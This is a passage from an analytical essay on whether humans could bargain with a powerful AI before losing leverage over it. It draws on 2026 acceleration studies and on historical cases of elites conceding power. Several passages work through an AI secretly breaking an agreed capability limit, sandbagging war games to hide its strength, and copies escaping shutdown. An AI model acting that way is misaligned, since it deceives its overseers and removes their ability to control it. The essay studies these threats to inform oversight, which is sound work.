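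Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

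Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. They still need computing power to test their ideas, and good ideas get harder to find as they use up the easy ones. She estimates that AI may be making their labour about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

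Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This affects how quickly the window could close, because AI-driven acceleration could reinforce itself, while acceleration that needs ever more compute could slow down when chips or money run short.

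Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speed-up, but he still finds it plausible that such a shortage would slow progress later.

Other measures give very different speeds. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, trained since GPT-3.5, predict text from its own code, which they had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So AI progress has recently become 1.4, 1.9 or seven times faster, depending on the measure and whose models it includes.

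None of these studies measures h, the chance that humans would win a conflict. That chance also depends on how well people defend their computers, who controls armed robots, and whether governments would act together. A model could become much better at programming without gaining access to anything it could use as a weapon, while another might need only a slight improvement to break into a system that controls thousands of machines.

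The speed of AI progress could still determine whether peace holds. Suppose humans' chance of winning had been falling from 50% by five points a year, and faster AI progress doubled that to ten. Humans could have accepted the slower decline, but the faster one would give them a reason to attack, because in the yearly version of the model peace would be worth at most 4.6 to them and fighting 4.95. Nobody knows whether humans' chance of winning falls at a rate that matches any measure researchers now track.

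### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Before a better model can run a ministry or a power grid, officials have to test it, change how they work, and decide what to let it control. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform.

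If they are right, humans' chance of winning might fall slowly even while AI test scores rose quickly. An AI that depended on organisations to give it access would gain power in many small steps, and at each one people could refuse to go further or ask for something in return. This would be close to the gradual shift in power under which Fearon expects bargaining to work.

Their argument is weaker for an AI that takes access without asking, because breaking into a computer system doesn't require its owner to reorganise anything. Slow institutions could also take too long to notice a threat or agree on a response. And AI companies seem to be adopting their own models very quickly, if Anthropic's staff are right about their speed-up. The balance of power could therefore shift inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy changes much.

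### Three dates

The bargaining window could close in stages, with people losing different kinds of leverage years apart.

| Date | What humans lose | What they may still have |
|---|---|---|
| AI can survive shutdown | The ability to end it by switching off every copy | Armed force, sabotage and the AI's need for their labour |
| AI can win a conflict | Most of their chance of defeating it | The ability to damage it, and the AI's need for their labour |
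| AI can do without people | The leverage that comes from their labour | Sabotage of any equipment they can still reach |

These dates could come in a different order. An AI might conquer the world while it still needed human technicians, or it might run a self-sufficient desert settlement that human armies could easily destroy. The window closes completely only when people can no longer seriously set the AI back, but the terms they could get might become much worse well before then.

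METR's results seem most relevant to predicting when AI could survive shutdown, because finding and using other computers is largely a software problem. They are much less useful for predicting when AI could do without people, which depends on robots and factories. Forecasters' estimates for that range from within ten years to fifty years away or more.

An AI's ability to survive shutdown is also the change most likely to come suddenly. A developer might be able to stop every copy of a model one day and not know where some of them are the next. Replacing human workers would take many factories and years of construction, so people would have far more time to negotiate. Any deal that relied on people's ability to shut the AI down would have to be in force before the first copy escaped.

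### Slowing the shift

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-period model, such a limit could help the AI too. Suppose unrestricted growth would reduce humans' chance of winning a war from 50% to 5%. Humans would attack before their chance fell, and the war would be worth 4.95 to the AI. If a limit kept humans' later chance at 45%, the AI could keep the peace by giving them 90% of the first period's resources and end up with 6.05.

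But the AI would do even better by accepting the limit and then secretly breaking it. If nobody noticed, it would get 9.65. If people caught it and attacked while their chance was still 50%, it would get 4.95. The AI would therefore keep to the limit only if it thought people had at least a 77% chance of catching it in time.

Limits on computing power may be easier to check than limits on capability, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model could do. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict companies' research compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and their compute also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. With compute held constant, it would still be about 3.5 times as fast, so a limit on compute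 would reduce the speedup but not prevent it.

Developers also have to accept limits together, because a company that slowed down alone might leave a less careful rival with the most capable system. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Humans could also try to become stronger. Kapoor and his colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and a society that could withstand more attacks would have a better chance of winning and keep it for longer. But if people suddenly became better at destroying AI, the AI would have a reason to strike early, just as its own growth gives people a reason to. It would be safer to build up defences gradually, starting with those that protect people without threatening an AI that leaves them alone.

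### Seeing the window close

People would need to track their own chances directly to know how much time was left. Goldstein suggests testing the AI abilities that matter most in war and running war games between humans and AI systems. If governments repeated the same war games with each new generation of models, the share humans won would be the best available estimate of h.

Detecting a change in the odds would take many exercises. If humans won 18 out of 20 one year and 16 the next, the difference could easily be luck. An AI that wanted to hide its strength might also lose on purpose, so the humans' record would be the most optimistic estimate of their chances.

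Shutdown drills could show whether a model was close to surviving shutdown, and the number of workers still needed to produce AI could show how close AI was to doing without people. The direction and speed of change would matter more than any one result. A 50% chance of winning can be safe or dangerous, depending on what people expect it to be a year later.

Results would also have to come out quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned models from 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, and at the current pace time horizons double in less time than that.

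A credible study showing that humans' chance of winning a conflict with the AI would soon fall from 50% to 5% could itself be dangerous, because it would give humans a reason to attack and the AI a reason to attack first. It would be much less dangerous if it came while developers could still stop every copy of the model, since they could respond by pausing the next training run.

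## Whether protection outlasts the power that won it

If people won good terms from an AI while they could still hurt it, those terms would have to hold after people lost that ability. Human politics offers some evidence on whether they would, because groups have often won concessions by threatening the powerful and later become less of a threat.

### Votes won under threat

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why an elite that fears a revolution might have to give people the vote instead of buying them off. People can rarely threaten a revolution, because they first have to organise. Suppose they manage it one year in ten, and the elite buys them off that year with food and lower rents worth 10 units. It has no reason to pay in the other nine years, so they get an average of one unit a year. If they foresee this, they may prefer to revolt while they can. The vote is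 a better offer because it gives them influence even in years when they cannot threaten a revolution.

Humans in the bargaining window would also be able to threaten an AI only temporarily, so the theory suggests that they should ask for lasting influence rather than payments the AI could later stop.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which spread across England along the main roads. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the results of the 1831 election, which was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported reform, and nearly all Tories opposed it.

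Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for past voting. Across England, their share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 points of that rise to the riots and call this about half, though it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods produced estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots did not predict how constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the rioting, which makes it less likely that areas with more riots favoured reform anyway.

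The rioters did not get the vote. The act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, by admitting people with enough property. The Whigs had long wanted to give these people the vote and expected their support, but put down the labourers' riots by force. An AI under threat might similarly make concessions to the governments and companies it found most useful, and give nothing to the people sabotaging its data centres.

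Fear was only one of the reasons for parliamentary reform in Britain. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. They found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members of parliament, but unrest in the countryside did not. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were also important.

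The link between threats and voting rights also appears outside Britain. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat to each elite by counting revolutionary events in other countries, which could inspire people at home and frighten their rulers. One extra event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds of a major reform, so a country with a 10% chance of reform would instead have a chance of about 16%. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report a similar pattern in Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

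*Conquered or Granted?*, a worldwide statistical study, found that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but to women mostly for electoral reasons. Once parties representing different classes were competing for power, each considered whether women's votes would help it. Similarly, humans who could no longer threaten AIs might still benefit if rival AIs wanted their support, as long as they had some to give.

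In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites can also respond to a threat with repression. Let σ be the cost of repression, L what the elite loses in each period by sharing power, and β its discount factor. It prefers sharing power to repression if:

σ > L/(1−β)

With a discount factor of 0.9, losing one unit per period adds up to 10 units, so the elite shares power if it would lose more than that through repression. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss from repression would have to exceed 100 units. A patient AI would therefore be harder to threaten into sharing power than a human elite, and robots might also reduce the losses from repression. It would be easier to threaten the AI into concessions that took very little from it, such as letting people live.

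The model assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. In Europe, an elite that tried would have faced many of the same people again, who could still riot. Governments also needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. So the spread of the vote is good evidence that a temporary threat can win a lasting concession, but the new voters never had to rely on the vote alone.

### Rulers who could still fight

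Rulers who lose office are a harsher test, because their successors may have little use for them. The political scientist Alexandre Debs (2010) models a leader who has just lost power and can't credibly promise never to use violence to regain it. His rivals may solve this commitment problem by killing him, and they are more likely to do so when his capacity for violence is greater.

Debs returned to the question in *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), using data on dictators from 1946 to 2004. The table shows his figures as reported in Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?*.

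| Who replaced the ruler | Military rulers killed | Other rulers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Another dictator | 28 of 203 (14%) | 21 of 275 (8%) |
| A democracy | 0 of 51 | 0 of 45 |

When one dictator replaced another, the new dictator was almost twice as likely to kill his predecessor if the predecessor was a military ruler. Debs argues that military rulers, as specialists in violence, were dangerous to anyone who held power by force. Elections make skill in violence less important, so a democratic leader has less to fear from a retired general.

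If new democracies had killed military rulers at the same 14% rate, about seven of the 51 would have died, so luck probably doesn't explain why none did. But dictators who expected to be safe may have been more willing to allow elections. The count of zero deaths also depends on how one classifies the transitions. Another list of dictators who ruled just before a democracy includes Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who was executed by firing squad in 1989.

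Debs's comparison also does not show how much force each ruler still had after he fell, because "military" describes where a ruler's power came from, not how many troops stayed loyal. Military rulers may also die more often because they tend to lose power in coups, which are dangerous for everyone involved.

In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) looked at rulers who had kept some power through the law. They studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, and checked whether the outgoing ruler suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Five of 54 rulers (9%) did when the new democracy kept a constitution written under a dictatorship, compared with 14 of 59 (24%) when it did not.

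Such constitutions often gave the old elite extra seats, vetoes or a strong army. Part of the difference could be because only strong elites were able to impose them, although it remained when Albertus and Menaldo used statistical methods meant to account for this. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's constitution made members of his regime senators for life and let the armed forces choose their own commander. He gave up the presidency safely in 1990. Eight years later he was arrested in Britain, where his constitution had no force. Albertus and Menaldo count him as unpunished because they followed rulers for only a year.

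Debs's results suggest that the power to fight endangers a fallen ruler, while Albertus and Menaldo's suggest that keeping some power protects him. Both could be right. A deposed general who might return at any time is dangerous to his successor however well the successor treats him. Chile's army was mainly a danger to a government that broke the agreement, which gave the government a reason to honor it. Neither study measures this difference directly.

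Democratic leaders also expect to lose office one day, so they have a personal interest in the safety of former leaders. An AI that expected to stay in power forever would not share that interest. It might see armed humans more as rivals for power than as harmless former leaders.

### Aristocrats and pensioners

Barnett uses the European aristocracy to argue that a group can lose power peacefully without becoming poor. Industrialisation reduced the landowners' share of wealth and influence, but it also made the economy much bigger. Many aristocrats prospered, and some became industrialists. In Britain, hereditary peers remained rich through the twentieth century, although their share of the country's wealth fell. In his comment on Leong's post, Barnett points out that humans could receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live very well.

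*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but still lost their dominant position. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. The essay predicts that AIs will build up capital in the same way, even if humans own everything at first, and that human owners would struggle to control AI managers who understood the business far better than they did.

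Small losses of share add up quickly in a fast-growing economy. If humans kept 99% of their share in each round of investment, they would have lost half of it after 69 rounds. If they kept only 50% each time, they would have less than 1% of their original share after seven. According to the essay, established owners usually capture less than half of new wealth.

The essay agrees with Barnett that people could still become richer. Suppose humans start out owning the whole economy, which doubles in each round while their share falls by a tenth. After ten rounds they would own about 35% of the economy but be 357 times as rich. If their share halved each round, their wealth would not grow, and AIs that kept getting richer could outbid them for land and energy. Whether a declining group stays comfortable therefore depends on how fast its share falls compared with how fast the economy grows.

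All this assumes that the group can keep what it owns. British landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, so they could influence the laws that protected them while their economic position weakened. In many other countries, as the essay notes, the aristocracy declined violently. The peaceful cases show that a powerful class can decline comfortably, but they don't show that it usually does.

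Patel compares pensioners to humans supported by AIs. Pensioners resemble people in an automated economy more closely, since most no longer work. But retirement takes away only their ability to strike, not their votes or their family ties to younger workers. They therefore show that people can live well without selling their labour, as long as they keep other kinds of influence.

### States that do not need their people

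David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks such influence would not last. He told Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the past few centuries because those states needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence without any AI deliberately seizing power. As companies replaced workers with AI, governments would depend less on those workers' taxes, and the companies could use their profits to shape politics and culture.

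In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument based on countries that live off oil and minerals. They think states and companies look after people who bring in money or who can affect their hold on power through votes or threats. A government funded by oil gains little from building schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and governments funded by it still need human soldiers and officials.

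But the record of oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

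Oman's rulers could have lived off the oil and neglected everyone else, but they expanded public services, so a state can treat people well without needing their labour. Eibl and Hertog think that whether such rulers provide for their people depends on how they judge the threats to their survival. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, rebels were fighting his government in Dhofar province. The rebellion was over by the mid-1970s, but public services continued to expand. Protection in Oman outlasted the threat that may have prompted it, although Qaboos could still have feared another rebellion.

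Norway is a more hopeful example. Drago and Laine count it among the countries that live off resources, but Norwegians had the vote long before they found oil, and they have kept both their rights and their public services. This fits the hope that people can secure lasting rights before their labour loses its value. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still run its ministries and serve in its army. Their rights have survived a partial loss of economic leverage, and full automation would take away much more.

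How human rulers behave may also be a misleading guide to whether an AI would let people live. By Greenblatt's estimate, letting them live would take a far smaller share of the AI's resources than basic health care takes of a country's oil money. Rulers' behavior is a better guide to whether an AI would give people a large share of its wealth.

### Shared families, laws and time

Groups that stayed safe after losing power usually had much in common with the people who replaced them. Aristocrats and industrialists used the same courts and could marry into each other's families. Workers and pensioners often belong to the same household. Without such ties, as between the Europeans and American Indians in Hume's example, the stronger side found it much easier to ignore justice. AIs might feel some connection to the civilisation that trained them, but nobody can infer that from how human classes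 treated one another.

Time also helped, because people left out of one bargain could organise for the next. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 left out labourers, and it took about a century for all adults to get the vote. If AI capabilities keep growing at their present speed, humans may not have time to correct a bad agreement.

Even the long survival of the vote is weaker evidence than it seems. *Is Democracy a Fad?* points out that trends lasting centuries often reverse, and that dictatorship has been the norm for nearly all of recorded history. Democracy has spread during two centuries in which industrial states needed educated workers and large armies. None of the protected groups lost the leverage of its labour, weapons, votes and family ties with the powerful all at once, as humanity could in a handover to AI.
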